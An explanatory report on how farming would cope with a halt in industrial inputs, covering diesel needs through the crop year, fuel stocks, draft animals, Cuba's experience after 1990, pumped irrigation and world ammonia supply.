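Farmers can lose a ripe crop if their combines have no diesel for two weeks, whereas fertile soil can go years without phosphate fertilizer. Crops need fairly little fuel per hectare, so in a shortage, getting fuel to the right farms on time would be harder than finding enough of it.

### Fuel through a crop year

Iowa State University Extension's *Fuel Required for Field Operations* gives the average diesel use for each pass over a field. The table shows these figures, converted to litres, for a maize crop grown with moderate tillage. Actual use can be 35% higher or lower, depending on the soil and the tractor. The waiting times are rough because they depend on the weather.

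| Operation | Diesel (L/ha) | How long the job can usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chisel ploughing | 10 | Farmers can often skip it for a season |
| Preparing the seedbed | 6 | As for ploughing |
| Injecting ammonia fertilizer | 5 | Weeks |
| Sowing | 5 | Two or three weeks, with some loss of yield |
| Spraying twice | 2 | Days for fungicides, a week or two for herbicides |
| Combining | 14 | A week or two for ripe wheat in wet weather, several weeks for standing maize |
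| Hauling grain to a nearby store | 2 | About a day |
| Total | 44 | |

Michigan State University Extension's *Taming farm fuel costs using farm level planning* gives a cost for an example maize crop that implies slightly more, about 51 litres. Wheat can take less because farmers plough less deeply for it. eXtension's *Reducing tillage to save fuel* gives about 13 litres for ploughing wheat land and 21 for row crops such as maize.

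Drying grain can take more energy than all the fieldwork. In a comparison of farm energy use, Iowa State University Extension (2025) assumes that a dryer removes 5 percentage points of moisture from a maize crop of 11 tonnes per hectare. Evaporating that water, nearly 700 kilograms per hectare, at roughly 5 megajoules per kilogram takes as much energy as 95 litres of diesel contain. Most dryers burn propane or natural gas and have electric fans, so a farm with plenty of diesel could still lose wet grain if it lacked gas or electricity.

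Long-distance haulage also uses considerable diesel. Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled*, put the energy use of trucks at 2.2 megajoules per tonne-kilometre. At that rate, trucking the same 11 tonnes for 100 kilometres burns about 67 litres. Trains and barges need much less fuel.

Farmers could save the most diesel by not tilling. CropWatch's *Fuel Requirements* puts fuel use before harvest at 49 litres per hectare with a plough and 13 with no tillage. But farmers who don't till usually rely on herbicides to kill the weeds that a plough would bury, and an input halt would stop herbicides too. The minimum is about 20 litres per hectare, which is the total of the Iowa figures for sowing without tillage, combining and hauling to a nearby store.

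### Work that cannot wait

Harvest has the least room for delay. Rain can make ripe wheat sprout in the ear, and soybean pods can split and drop their beans. Maize can stand longer unless a storm flattens it. According to KBIA's *Diesel has never been more expensive. That's squeezing farmers as harvest begins* (2026), wind and rain in August 2026 brought down about 400 hectares of maize on one Illinois farm, and the farmer expected to need more time and fuel to harvest it.

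Farms also burn the most fuel at harvest. *Record diesel surge hits farmers just as fall harvests begin* (Ingram and Thanawala, 2026) describes a Missouri farmer whose combine uses 760 litres a day and who expected to run it for 30 days. At the Iowa rates, 760 litres is enough to harvest about 56 hectares of maize or 81 of soybeans. A 3,000-litre farm tank would run this combine for about four days.

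Neighbouring farms harvest at about the same time, so they would all run short of diesel together. Two weeks without diesel would do northern Europe's wheat almost no harm in January, but could destroy much of the ripe crop in late July if the weather was wet.

High diesel prices can also lead farmers to leave a crop unharvested. In Narcity's *Farmers stomach high diesel prices*, a Canadian farmer says he left mature hay on wet ground because going back for it would use too much expensive fuel. He had enough feed left from earlier years. Grain is worth more per hectare, so farmers have a stronger reason to harvest it.

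### How long stored fuel would last

In the model by Moersdorf and colleagues, farm machinery runs normally for a year after the grid fails and then stops. Farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe) of oil products a year. The researchers estimate above-ground stocks at 147 Mtoe of diesel and 172 Mtoe of gasoline. The diesel would last farming 1.3 years, which they treat as about one year. They leave the gasoline for essential transport.

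The model's stock figures come from Denkenberger and colleagues, who estimated them from storage capacity. Terminals and tank farms in the United States can hold 30 billion litres of diesel and 40 billion of gasoline, and Denkenberger's team multiplied both by five to estimate world capacity. For diesel, this gives 150 billion litres, or about 130 Mtoe at the usual energy content, somewhat less than the 147 Mtoe in the model. The 150 billion litres would last farms 14 months, or 7 months if the tanks were half full.

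The estimate leaves out fuel in pipelines, trucks, filling stations and homes, so the true stock could also be larger. Denkenberger and colleagues describe their calculations as accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Stocks also change from year to year. In September 2026, *Global diesel shortage likely to last into 2027* (Khan and Cavale, 2026) reported a worldwide shortage. A halt during such a shortage would start with less diesel in storage.

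However, growing crops takes much less than 111 Mtoe. At 44 litres per hectare, fieldwork on all 1,500 million hectares of the world's cropland would use about 57 Mtoe. Actual use is lower, because many farmers have no tractor. Irrigation pumps and livestock farms account for part of the remaining 111 Mtoe. At the minimum of 20 litres per hectare, fieldwork would use about 26 Mtoe a year, and 130 Mtoe would last five years.

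A study of New Zealand, *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024), also found that growing staple food takes little fuel. Growing enough wheat to feed the whole country would take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, or about one litre per person.

### Priority and delivery

These calculations depend on farms getting the fuel before other users. The world burns very roughly 1,400 Mtoe of diesel and similar fuels a year, so the 147 Mtoe would last less than six weeks in ordinary use. Each week of ordinary consumption before rationing would use up about three months' supply for the world's farms. The New Zealand study found that the country's stored diesel would last weeks in ordinary use and months under strict rationing.

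Reserving gasoline for transport does not solve the problem either, because most heavy trucks, trains and barges run on diesel. Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger (2024), in *Wood Gasification*, estimated that stocks would last an average of 195 days if used for both food production and food transport. If a halt began just after one harvest, stocks could run out before the next.

As long as markets worked, farmers might get some priority for diesel even without rationing, because they could outbid many other users. By September 2026, US diesel cost 60% more than before the Iran war, but the Missouri farmer said he had to harvest anyway. At close to $5 a gallon, fuel for the Michigan maize crop costs about $68 per hectare, a few percent of what the crop would normally sell for. Being able to pay more would help farmers much less if a power failure also shut down banks and payment systems, or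 if an army took the fuel.

Moersdorf and colleagues' weaker assumption is that enough transport continues for farmers to receive their inputs. They cite two works for this. One of them, *Providing Non-food Needs if Industry is Disabled* by Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, assumes that no electrical or fuel-powered machine works immediately after the catastrophe. It proposes ships and barges pulled by kites, and railway cars pulled by kites and animals. These might move people and grain, but they are not evidence that diesel would reach farms in time for harvest.

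Getting fuel out of storage without grid power seems possible but slow. Terminals normally load trucks with electric pumps, and most filling stations store their fuel underground, but workers could use generators, engine-driven pumps or hand pumps. Farm tanks often stand above ground and can drain by gravity. Someone would still have to decide which farms to supply and send trucks there, perhaps without telephones. If an electromagnetic pulse caused the outage and also damaged the tractors' electronics, the fuel would be of little use.

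### Wood gas and vegetable oil

Wood heated with too little air to burn completely gives off a mixture of gases, including carbon monoxide and hydrogen, that can run an engine. According to the US Forest Service, people in Europe, Asia and Australia used this wood gas in cars and generators when petroleum ran short in the Second World War. The gas suits petrol engines best. A diesel engine has no spark plugs, so it still needs a little diesel to ignite the gas unless a mechanic converts it.

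Nelson and colleagues found that wood gas, fuller vehicles and lower food consumption could together stretch the fuel stocks from 195 to 757 days, enough for at least two annual harvests. Diesel remained the limiting fuel in every scenario. If mechanics first had to build the gasifiers, the benefit would come too late for an early harvest. Stationary engines are easier to convert than tractors, and FAO points to those that drive water pumps and mills in rural areas.

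Diesel engines can also burn fuel made from vegetable oil. A good hectare of canola yields about 3 tonnes of seed, which gives about 1,300 litres of oil, enough for the fieldwork on about 30 hectares of maize. If canola yields halved without fertilizer, a farm would need about 6% of its land for fuel. The crop takes a season to grow, and the seed must then be pressed. Raw oil can clog injectors, and turning it into biodiesel requires methanol and a catalyst, which usually come from chemical plants. The University of Otago's *Greater fuel resilience needed* reports that New Zealand could power its farm machinery with canola biodiesel, but only if it planned and invested long before a crisis.

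### Draft animals and hand labour

Moersdorf and colleagues say one draft animal can typically work 7.4 hectares, but they lower this to 5 hectares because modern cattle are bred for meat or milk. At those rates, working the world's cropland would take 200–300 million animals. There are about 200 million working animals today, by rough estimates, but many are donkeys and horses that carry loads or pull carts. Most working animals also live in poorer countries, where farmers depend less on diesel.

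The shortage of draft animals would be worst in rich countries. American farmers harvest about 120 million hectares, which would take 24 million animals if each worked 5 hectares. The country had about that many horses and mules when their numbers peaked in the 1910s, but few of its horses do farm work now.

The world had about 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, which is plenty to train. An experienced handler can teach a grown steer to pull in a few months. Breeding new oxen takes much longer, because a cow carries a calf for nine months and an ox takes about four years to reach full strength. Oxen bred after a halt would do little work before the fifth year, so until then farmers would depend on existing cattle. The model assumes that people slaughter most livestock in the first year, so farmers would have to pick out the animals fit for work before the slaughter.

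If 300 million animals worked in pairs, they would need 150 million yokes and ploughs. Farmers in South Asia and Africa still use such equipment, but industrial countries have very little. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people could make and distribute the tools, and write that yields would fall further if they could not. Their model also leaves out the animals' feed and health, and whether farmers know how to work them.

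Without machines, one farmer can grow 4 hectares of wheat, enough for about 20 people, according to Denkenberger and colleagues. At that rate, 375 million people could farm all the world's cropland, fewer than half of those who work in agriculture now. But the United States would need 30 million farmers, about ten times the number of people who work on its farms today.

Without diesel, harvest would be the hardest part of the year. Cutting a hectare of wheat with a sickle takes one person roughly a week, so 4 hectares would take a month, longer than ripe wheat can safely stand in wet weather. A skilled worker with a scythe might cut the same 4 hectares in about ten days, and a large combine can harvest them in an hour.

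### Cuba after 1990

Cuban farming was highly mechanized when the country lost its Soviet oil. In 1989 Cuba had more tractors per person and per hectare than any other Latin American country and imported 57% of its food, according to SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*. It also imported nearly half of its fertilizer and 82% of its pesticides. As oil deliveries faltered, the agriculture ministry idled 10,000 tractors on livestock and forestry farms and replaced them with horse carts and oxen. Reuters' *Cuba Idles Tractors Due to Fuel Shortage* reports that the cuts exempted sugar cane, the main export crop.

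Some older Cuban farmers still knew how to plough with oxen, an advantage that most rich countries would lack. Farm Radio International's *Cuba Parks its Tractors and Returns to Oxen* describes how others learned from them while the government supported a breeding programme. According to Cuba Standard (2017), the recovery relied mainly on oxen and was slow, lasting until the late 1990s.

SourceWatch's *Organic Agriculture in Cuba During the Special Period* reports that vegetable production fell by 34% between 1989 and 1995. Root and tuber production rose by 5%, mainly because of potatoes. By 1998, harvests of these crops were larger than in 1989. Beef production fell, partly because farmers kept thousands of male cattle for work. Livestock farms had also lost their imported feed.

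Production was already low in 1989, which made that level easier to regain. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence than supporters of low-input farming often claim that oxen and organic methods can replace fuel and chemicals. University of Florida IFAS Extension cites Cuban scholars who found that production in key parts of farming had stagnated or fallen since about 1980, despite plentiful tractors and heavy fertilizer use. Losing tractors may therefore have harmed Cuba less than it would harm a country that used them well.

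Vegetables and roots also suit hand labour better than large field crops do. Cuba's sugar production fell from about 8 million tonnes in 1990 to less than 4 million in 1995 and stayed low, even though sugar had priority for fuel. Losing fertilizer and the Soviet market contributed to that fall, so diesel shortages alone don't explain it. Cuba also kept some fuel and could still import food while it rebuilt its ox teams, but no country could count on either in a worldwide halt.

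When fuel ran short again in 2019, the district of Los Palacios had 780 pairs of oxen, which a local official called insufficient (*Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba*, Gulf Today, 2019). Cuba had almost 200,000 pack animals in total, according to *Oxen, horses back to farm work due to fuel shortage*. Even if every animal could plough 5 hectares, together they would cover only about a third of the country's cropland.

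Cuba's rice production had fallen to 111,000 tonnes by 2025, 36% of its 2018 level, according to official data in CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026). Farmers lacked other supplies as well as fuel. Many rice growers had gone back to using oxen, and work brigades in four provinces had taken over sowing and fertilizing from aircraft that were grounded. By the end of April 2026, farmers had completed only 70% of the planting campaign.

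## Pumped irrigation

Irrigated land makes up about a fifth of the world's cropland and produces about 40% of the world's food. Canals bring water to much of this land by gravity and could keep running if farm inputs were cut off. The rest depends on pumps, and farmers whose pumps stop during the growing season can lose a crop they have already sown and fertilized.

FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) estimates that 22.5% of cropland had irrigation equipment in 2022 and produced 48% of the value of all crops. The share of value is higher than the share of food because farmers often irrigate expensive crops such as fruit and vegetables. FAO estimates that irrigated land yields 76% more per harvest than rain-fed land, is harvested 25% more often, and grows crops worth 45% more. Excluding the price difference, an irrigated hectare produces 1.76 × 1.25 = 2.2 times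 as much as a rain-fed one. At that ratio, 22.5% of cropland produces 39% of output, close to the usual figure of 40%.

### Canals and wells

Chiarelli, D'Odorico and colleagues report in *Global crop-specific energy demand for irrigation* that rivers, lakes and reservoirs supply about 61% of irrigated land but account for only 16% of the energy that irrigation uses. Wells supply the other 39% of the land and account for 84% of the energy. These figures imply that irrigating a hectare takes about 0.9 gigajoules a year with surface water and about 7.5 with groundwater, the energy in 200 litres of diesel.

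Some farms that use surface water need pumps too. Many Egyptian farmers lift water from canals that run slightly below their fields, and sprinklers need pressure whatever the water source. Irrigating wheat with river water and a diesel pump takes 0.5 gigajoules per hectare if farmers let the water run over the field and 8.35 if they use sprinklers. People still have to open gates and clear silt on canals fed by gravity, but on many systems they could do this by hand.

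If land irrigated with groundwater is as productive as other irrigated land, it grows about 15% of the world's crops (39% of the 39% grown on irrigated land). Including crops grown with water pumped from rivers and canals would raise the share that depends on pumps by an uncertain amount.

### Grid, diesel and solar pumps

Grid-powered pumps stop as soon as the power fails, while diesel pumps run until their fuel runs out. Stand-alone solar pumps need neither the grid nor fuel, but few countries have many of them.

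India's latest census of small irrigation works counted 23.1 million, of which 94.8% draw on groundwater, according to a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. Abhipedia, an exam-preparation site that summarises the census, reports that 76% use electricity and 22.2% diesel, or roughly 17.6 million electric and 5.1 million diesel pumps. About 58% of the works have submersible pumps, which sit deep in the well and have a sealed electric motor. A farmer could not connect a tractor or diesel engine to such a pump and would need a generator.

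Official figures on solar pumps make India look better protected against grid failure than it is. By the end of July 2026, the government had "solarised" 2.84 million irrigation pumps, according to The Tribune's *Over 51 lakh households benefit under PM Surya Ghar* (2026). Only about 1.15 million of these were stand-alone pumps, according to IANS's *Narmada Tops Gujarat Solar Pump Installations* (2026). Most of the others are ordinary electric pumps on rural power lines that now get electricity from a solar plant, as The Indian Express' *PM-KUSUM revamp on the cards* explains. Such plants normally switch off when the grid fails, to protect repair crews, so engineers would have to modify them before they could power pumps during an outage. Stand-alone solar pumps protect about 5% of India's small irrigation works.

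Solar pumps are much more common in Pakistan. The Pakistan Bureau of Statistics (2020) lists 1.83 million tubewells (narrow drilled wells) and lift pumps. Its counts suggest that about half of the tubewells use diesel, over a quarter use solar panels and less than a quarter use the grid, with some able to use more than one source. The Express Tribune (2026), citing the government's economic survey, reports that farmers' use of grid electricity fell by 42.3% in a year, from 4,566 to 2,636 gigawatt-hours. BOL News' *Pakistan shifts toward cleaner energy as installed capacity hits 49,651 MW* dates the fall to the nine months to March 2026 and attributes it to solar and diesel pumps. Ember's *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* finds that solar power has largely displaced both diesel and the grid in farming.

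Pakistan might have enough solar panels to replace the electricity its farms took from the grid. The Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge* cites an estimate of 8.3 gigawatts of off-grid solar systems. With the equivalent of 4.5 hours of full sun a day, these would generate about 10,000 gigawatt-hours in nine months, more than twice what farms drew from the grid before the drop. But many of the panels are on homes and businesses, so people would have to move them or run cables to the wells.

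Bangladesh has around 1.6 million groundwater pumps, 80% of which run on diesel, according to the International Water Management Institute's *What the evidence says about solar irrigation and groundwater sustainability in Bangladesh* (2026).

China has 27% of the world's irrigated land, and its pumps run mostly on the grid. *Historical and future global irrigation energy consumption by fuel and region* (Zhang, Smith and Casper, 2026) projects that pumps there and in the United States will continue to run mostly on the grid, while solar pumping grows fastest in India and Pakistan. Iran gets roughly half or more of its farm water from wells, many of which have electric pumps. It also has qanats, old sloping tunnels that bring groundwater to the surface without pumps, but these supply only a small part of its water today.

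The US High Plains, which stretch from South Dakota to Texas, depend on wells into a large aquifer. The counties above it have 27.6% of the country's irrigated area but produce 44.7% of the emissions from irrigation energy, according to Colorado State University's *CSU researchers quantify greenhouse gas emissions from U.S. irrigation pumping*. Electric pumps are the most common in the United States. *Pathways to cost-optimal and net-zero emissions irrigation in the United States* finds that the country also has many diesel pumps and little solar pumping. Much of the High Plains uses centre pivots, long sprinkler arms that circle the field on wheels, and most of these need electricity both to pump water and to turn.

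### The energy of lifting water

The energy needed to lift water depends on its weight, the height of the lift and the efficiency of the pump:

E = ρghV/η

Here ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), h is the height in metres, V is the volume in cubic metres, and η is the share of the supplied energy that lifts the water. A crop grown through a dry season may need 5,000 cubic metres per hectare, equal to a layer of water 50 centimetres deep. Lifting that water 50 metres takes 1,000 × 9.81 × 50 × 5,000 = 2.45 billion joules, or about 680 kilowatt-hours, before losses.

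The table repeats the calculation for other depths, using Chiarelli and colleagues' assumed efficiencies of 56% for electric pumps and 21% for diesel. The last column is based on the assumption that one person can do 0.6 kilowatt-hours of useful work a day, with no losses.

| Lift | Energy before losses (kWh/ha) | Electricity (kWh/ha) | Diesel (L/ha) | Days of one person's labour per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
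| 1 m, from a canal | 14 | 24 | 6 | 23 |
| 7 m, from a shallow well | 95 | 170 | 45 | 160 |
| 50 m | 680 | 1,220 | 320 | 1,140 |
| 150 m | 2,040 | 3,650 | 960 | 3,410 |

A diesel pump lifting water 50 metres burns about seven times as much fuel per hectare as all the fieldwork on a maize crop. Human labour cannot replace it, because one person would need more than 1,100 days to lift the water for one hectare, and the crop needs it within about 100. Each hectare would therefore occupy 11 people every day. A pair of oxen might deliver 4 kilowatt-hours a day and would need 170 days.

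Short lifts are much easier. One person could raise a season's water from a canal one metre below the field in about three weeks, and Egyptian farmers made such lifts for thousands of years with levers, buckets and animal-driven wheels. Bangladeshi farmers have used foot-operated treadle pumps on shallow wells since the 1980s. These pumps work by suction, so they cannot raise water from more than about 7 metres down.

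Diesel could keep more wells running if farmers got it in time. Chiarelli and colleagues calculate that irrigating all of today's irrigated land with diesel pumps would take 2.05 billion gigajoules a year, or about 49 million tonnes of oil equivalent. Fieldwork on all the world's cropland takes another 57 million. World diesel stocks, roughly estimated at 130 million tonnes, would cover both for about 15 months if farms received all of the fuel. But most farmers with electric pumps have no spare engine or generator, so lack of equipment would probably limit them before lack of fuel.

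### How long water in the soil lasts

Farmland can supply some nitrogen to crops for years after farmers stop fertilizing it, but it holds only enough water for days or weeks. Loam stores about 150 millimetres of water that plants with roots one metre deep can reach, and most crops begin to suffer when they have used about half of it. Maize in a hot July uses 7 or 8 millimetres a day, so it would begin to suffer after about ten days without rain or irrigation. Wheat in the mild north Indian winter uses 2 or 3 millimetres a day and could last about a month. Sandy soils store at most half as much water as loam.

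Rice paddies have even less reserve. A field with 5–10 centimetres of standing water loses about a centimetre a day to evaporation, plant uptake and seepage, so its surface would be dry in five to ten days. Rice has shallow roots, so it begins to suffer soon afterwards.

After a wheat crop has received all its nitrogen, it still needs water until its grain is nearly full. If the pump stops mid-season, the farmer loses the benefit of the seed, fertilizer and diesel already used on the crop.

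### Yield losses at different growth stages

Agronomists have measured how much yield crops lose when they run short of water at different stages, and they summarise the results in a simple equation:

1 − Ya/Ym = Ky (1 − ETa/ETm)

Ya is the actual yield and Ym is the yield with ample water. ETa and ETm are the amounts of water the crop and soil give off in each case. Ky, the yield response factor, is larger at stages when a shortage does more damage. Standard values for winter wheat are about 0.2 during leaf and stem growth, 0.6 at flowering and 0.5 while the grain fills. The table shows the yield loss if a crop gets only half the water it needs, either in one stage or throughout the season.

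| Stage of the shortage | Winter wheat | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf and stem growth | 10% | 20% |
| Flowering | 30% | 75% |
| Grain filling | 25% | 25% |
| Whole season | 50% | about 60% |

The equation works best for water shortages of up to about half the crop's need, and it averages over many varieties and climates. It can also understate early damage on a dry seedbed. In northern India, farmers try never to miss the first irrigation, about three weeks after sowing, because wheat forms its main roots then.

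Rice is most sensitive to drought around flowering, when a lack of water can stop pollination and leave the husks empty. In field trials, a dry spell before the flower heads form commonly reduces yield by up to about 30%, while a severe one at flowering can destroy more than half the crop. Losses vary widely with the soil and how dry it gets.

If pumps stopped on 1 March, most north Indian wheat would be filling its grain and would still have some water in the soil, so a loss of up to about a quarter is plausible. Dry-season rice in Bangladesh would fare much worse, because it would be about to flower and would still need a month or more of irrigation. If pumps stopped in early December, Indian wheat would depend on winter rain for nearly its whole season.

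Farmers with a little power or fuel could save much of the harvest by watering when the crop is most sensitive to water shortage. One irrigation of 50 millimetres takes a tenth of the energy given in the earlier table, or 32 litres of diesel per hectare if the water is pumped from a depth of 50 metres. In maize, irrigating at flowering could prevent much of the loss, whereas applying the same water a month earlier would help far less.

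### When wells or farm power run short

Most of the evidence from real farms is about wells that slowly run dry. Satellite and census data from India suggest that if farmers lost groundwater where it is running out, the area planted in the dry winter season would fall by about a fifth nationwide and by about two-thirds in the worst-affected areas. More canal water would make up for only part of the loss, because canals do not reach many of the fields that wells do. These farmers would know before sowing that they had no water, whereas farmers facing a sudden halt would already have planted.

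Falling water tables also make the remaining water harder to reach without power. Farmers in the Khanewal district of Pakistan's Punjab are paying for deeper wells and stronger motors, according to The Tribune's *Pakistan: Falling groundwater levels* (2026). An agriculture official cited in the article blames water scarcity for lower yields but gives no measurements. Solar pumps can speed up the decline because farmers pay almost nothing to run them for longer. *The High Cost of Balochistan's Solar Transition* (2026) describes groundwater depletion as a threat to solar irrigation in that province. Solar power would protect harvests in a halt only while the wells still reached water.

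Short power cuts harm irrigated crops much less than a long outage does. Many Indian states already limit farm electricity to about eight hours a day, and farmers still grow full crops because the soil stores water between irrigations. A damaged grid that supplied each district for one day a week might therefore save much of the irrigated harvest. Direct evidence about longer outages is scarce. North Korea's electric irrigation pumps lost power in the 1990s, but its farms also ran short of fertilizer and fuel in those years, so the effect of the power loss is hard to isolate.

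### Could rain-fed crops replace irrigated ones?

Many irrigated fields get enough rain to grow something without pumps. Farmers in eastern Nebraska already grow rain-fed maize next to irrigated maize. Farther west and south on the High Plains, farmers could grow wheat or sorghum, but with much lower yields and often only after leaving the land unsown for a season to store moisture. In northern India, farmers could grow millet or sorghum in the monsoon and chickpeas or mustard on the moisture it leaves behind. Farmers would need seed for these crops and could not switch until the next sowing.

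Where irrigation allows a second or third crop, losing irrigation could mean losing that entire crop. Bangladesh grows more than half of its rice in the dry season, when there is too little rain for it. Its monsoon rice would still grow, but that harvest could not double to make up the loss.

Egypt, most of Sindh in southern Pakistan and the interior of Saudi Arabia get too little rain to grow grain without irrigation. Canals carry water from the Nile and the Indus to fields in Egypt and Sindh with little or no lifting, so farms there depend less on power than Saudi farms, which pump from deep wells and would have to stop without it.

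FAO rates more than half of the world's 300 million hectares of irrigated cropland as prime or good farmland even with few inputs. This is a rough estimate of how much of that land could still grow crops without irrigation, because the ratings mainly describe what land could produce with rain alone. However, irrigation may have raised the ratings of fields that already have it, so the estimate is probably too high.

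FAO's averages give a range for the effect on world production. If all the land that relies on wells produced only as much as average rain-fed land, it would lose 55% of its output, or about 8% of the world's crops. If it produced nothing, the loss would be about 15%. The true figure is probably between the two, since much of this land is drier than the average rain-fed farm but not desert. The loss would be larger if pumps stopped in mid-season across Asia, or if pumped surface water were also lost. Part of it would overlap with the loss caused by a lack of synthetic nitrogen.

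Farmers elsewhere could not quickly make up the difference by clearing new land. Replacing the 15% at today's rain-fed yields would take about 300 million hectares, nearly as much as all the cropland in India and the United States combined. The world's cropland grew by only 78 million hectares between 2001 and 2023, when farmers had plenty of diesel to clear land and fertilizer to make it productive.

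## Where ammonia is made, and the supply shocks of 2021–2022 and 2026

Dozens of countries make ammonia, but only a few export much nitrogen fertilizer. A war or an export ban in one of them can double the world price while removing only a small part of global supply. This happened in 2021–2022 and again in 2026. The two shocks are the best evidence of how farmers respond when nitrogen becomes scarce in many countries at once, although neither came close to a halt in inputs.

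### Production and trade

The table shows ammonia output in 2025, as estimated by Brioche and measured by nitrogen content.

| Country | Output (million tonnes of nitrogen) | Share of world output | Main raw material |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49 | 31% | Domestic coal |
| India | 15 | 9% | Natural gas, mostly imported |
| Russia | 15 | 9% | Domestic natural gas |
| United States | 14 | 9% | Domestic natural gas |
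| Indonesia | 6 | 4% | Domestic natural gas |
| Saudi Arabia | 5.2 | 3% | Domestic natural gas |
| Iran | 4.8 | 3% | Domestic natural gas |
| All others | 51 | 32% | Mostly natural gas |

Manufacturers usually make urea next to the ammonia plant that supplies it, so the geography of urea production is much the same as that of ammonia. China makes roughly a third of the world's urea and India about 15%.

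Most of this nitrogen stays in the country that makes it. The consultancy Rystad Energy, in MarineLink's *Ammonia, Fertilizer Trade Threatened by Strait of Hormuz Conflict* (2026), puts world trade in 2025 at 50.8 million tonnes of urea and 10.9 million tonnes of ammonia. That is about a quarter of urea production and 6% of ammonia production.

The largest producers are often minor exporters. *Fertilizer market developments* (Antip, 2025) reports that China exported almost no urea for two years before resuming in July 2025. FreshPlaza's *Iran conflict disrupts Gulf fertilizer trade* reports that Qatar makes only 2% of the world's ammonia but accounts for about 11% of urea exports, and that Iran accounts for 10–12% of urea exports. Russia is the largest urea exporter, with roughly a sixth of the trade.

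Exports are most concentrated around the Persian Gulf. The price-reporting company Argus estimates that the Gulf states ship 18.0 million tonnes of urea a year through the Strait of Hormuz, or 32% of seaborne trade, and 3.6 million tonnes of ammonia, or 21%. They also ship half of all seaborne sulphur, which factories need to turn phosphate rock into fertilizer. Other estimates of the Gulf's share of the urea trade range from Rystad's 21% to Bloomberg Intelligence's 45%.

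BIMCO, an association of shipowners, puts the Gulf's normal share of fertilizer shipments at 16% in MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026). News reports, such as The National's *Fertiglobe boosts UAE exports to 95% of production* (2026), often say that a third of all seaborne fertilizer passed through the strait, but that share fits urea better than fertilizer as a whole.

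The share of world production at stake is smaller still. By Argus's figures, the Gulf's urea and ammonia exports contain about 11 million tonnes of nitrogen, or 7% of the nitrogen in the world's ammonia output. Closing the strait completely would affect the other 93% of production only if it also cut off the gas used to make it.

Many countries depend on imported gas. India makes most of its own urea, but imported liquefied natural gas (LNG) supports about 85% of that production, according to EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global harvests in 2027* (2026). Much of South Asia's LNG comes from the same Gulf ports as its imported urea, so a closure of the Strait of Hormuz affects both India's urea imports and its own factories. China's coal-based plants are largely protected from a gas shortage.

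Rosa and Gabrielli (2023) estimated how many people depend on this trade. According to their summary in Rural 21, 1.07 billion people eat food that relies on imported fertilizer, and another 710 million eat food grown with fertilizer that their own country makes from imported gas. Together, these 1.78 billion people are more than a fifth of humanity and a little under half of those fed by synthetic nitrogen.

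Like Smil's nitrogen budget, this calculation converts nitrogen in food into a number of people, so it is not a forecast of deaths. It also covers only a loss of trade. Roughly 2 billion more people eat food grown with nitrogen their country makes from its own gas or coal, and a halt to inputs would stop those factories too.

### From high gas prices to a fertilizer shortage, 2021–2022

The first shock began with natural gas. As economies recovered from the pandemic in 2021, demand for gas rose while stores were low. The price of ammonia on the US Gulf Coast climbed from $245 per short ton in January to $603 in late October, according to Brioche.

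Gas prices rose much further in Europe. The benchmark Dutch price was below €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021, passed €100 by December and briefly exceeded €300 in August 2022. A tonne of ammonia takes about 10 megawatt-hours of gas to make, so at €100 the gas alone costs about €1,000. When ammonia sells for less than that, a producer saves money by shutting down and importing it.

European companies began to close plants in September 2021. Bergamin (2022) notes in *Producing fertiliser without carbon emissions* that some producers could no longer afford the gas to operate. By late August 2022, industry estimates of Europe's lost ammonia capacity ranged from about half to 70%. Most of the plants were undamaged and could restart when gas became cheaper. Meanwhile, European buyers bid for ammonia and urea from elsewhere, so part of Europe's shortage moved to poorer importers.

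Governments then restricted exports to protect their own farmers. From October 2021 China required inspections that held up fertilizer shipments, and its urea exports fell from about 5 million tonnes in 2021 to less than 3 million in 2022. Russia set export quotas for urea and ammonium nitrate in December 2021 and has extended them repeatedly since, according to the OPEC Fund (2026).

Fertilizer prices were already high when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Urea had risen from about $265 a tonne in January 2021 to more than $900 late that year. Western sanctions on Russia and Belarus exempted agricultural products but still disrupted trade, according to Food Security Portal's *Input Markets*. In April 2022, urea reached about $925 a tonne, and an average of nitrogen, phosphate and potash prices that Antip tracks reached its record of $815.

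Farmers cut fertilizer use, but by less than the price rise might suggest. Antip reports that world use of nitrogen, phosphate and potash fell for two years from a record 203 million tonnes in 2020, then rose by 6% to 200 million in 2024. These figures imply a low of about 189 million tonnes, 7% below the record. Nitrogen use fell by a smaller percentage than phosphate and potash use, and by 2024 had reached a new record of 115 million tonnes.

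The fall was uneven because many farmers never paid the world price. India's government fixes the retail price of urea and pays the difference, and sales there rose slightly in 2022–23. China's export limits kept more fertilizer in the country. Farmers in Europe, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa made most of the cuts. African farmers probably made some of the deepest cuts in percentage terms, but they use only a few percent of the world's nitrogen.

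### Why the harvests of 2022 and 2023 barely fell

The world harvested about 2.8 billion tonnes of cereals in 2022, within about 1% of the year before, and about 2.85 billion in 2023, a record at the time. Most of the small dip in 2022 has explanations other than the ammonia supply shock. The war cut Ukraine's grain harvest by roughly 30 million tonnes, about 1% of the world total, and drought damaged maize in the European Union.

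Harvests stayed stable mainly because farmers still applied almost all of their usual nitrogen. On the long-term response curve by van Grinsven and colleagues, a 5% cut in nitrogen lowers yield by about 2.5% on a field fertilized at the world's average rate, and by less than 1% on a heavily fertilized one. The first-season loss would be smaller because fertilizer from earlier seasons was still feeding the crop. Better varieties and other improvements normally add around 1% to the world harvest each year, which would hide much of that loss.

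High grain prices also helped in 2022. Extra nitrogen is profitable as long as the extra grain is worth more than the fertilizer, so if both prices double, the most profitable application rate stays the same. AsiaOne reports that Chicago wheat cost about twice as much in 2022 as in spring 2026, which helped farmers pay for fertilizer. It also quotes Shawn Arita, an agricultural economist at North Dakota State University, as saying that much of the world's fertilizer was "ultimately flowing through" in 2022.

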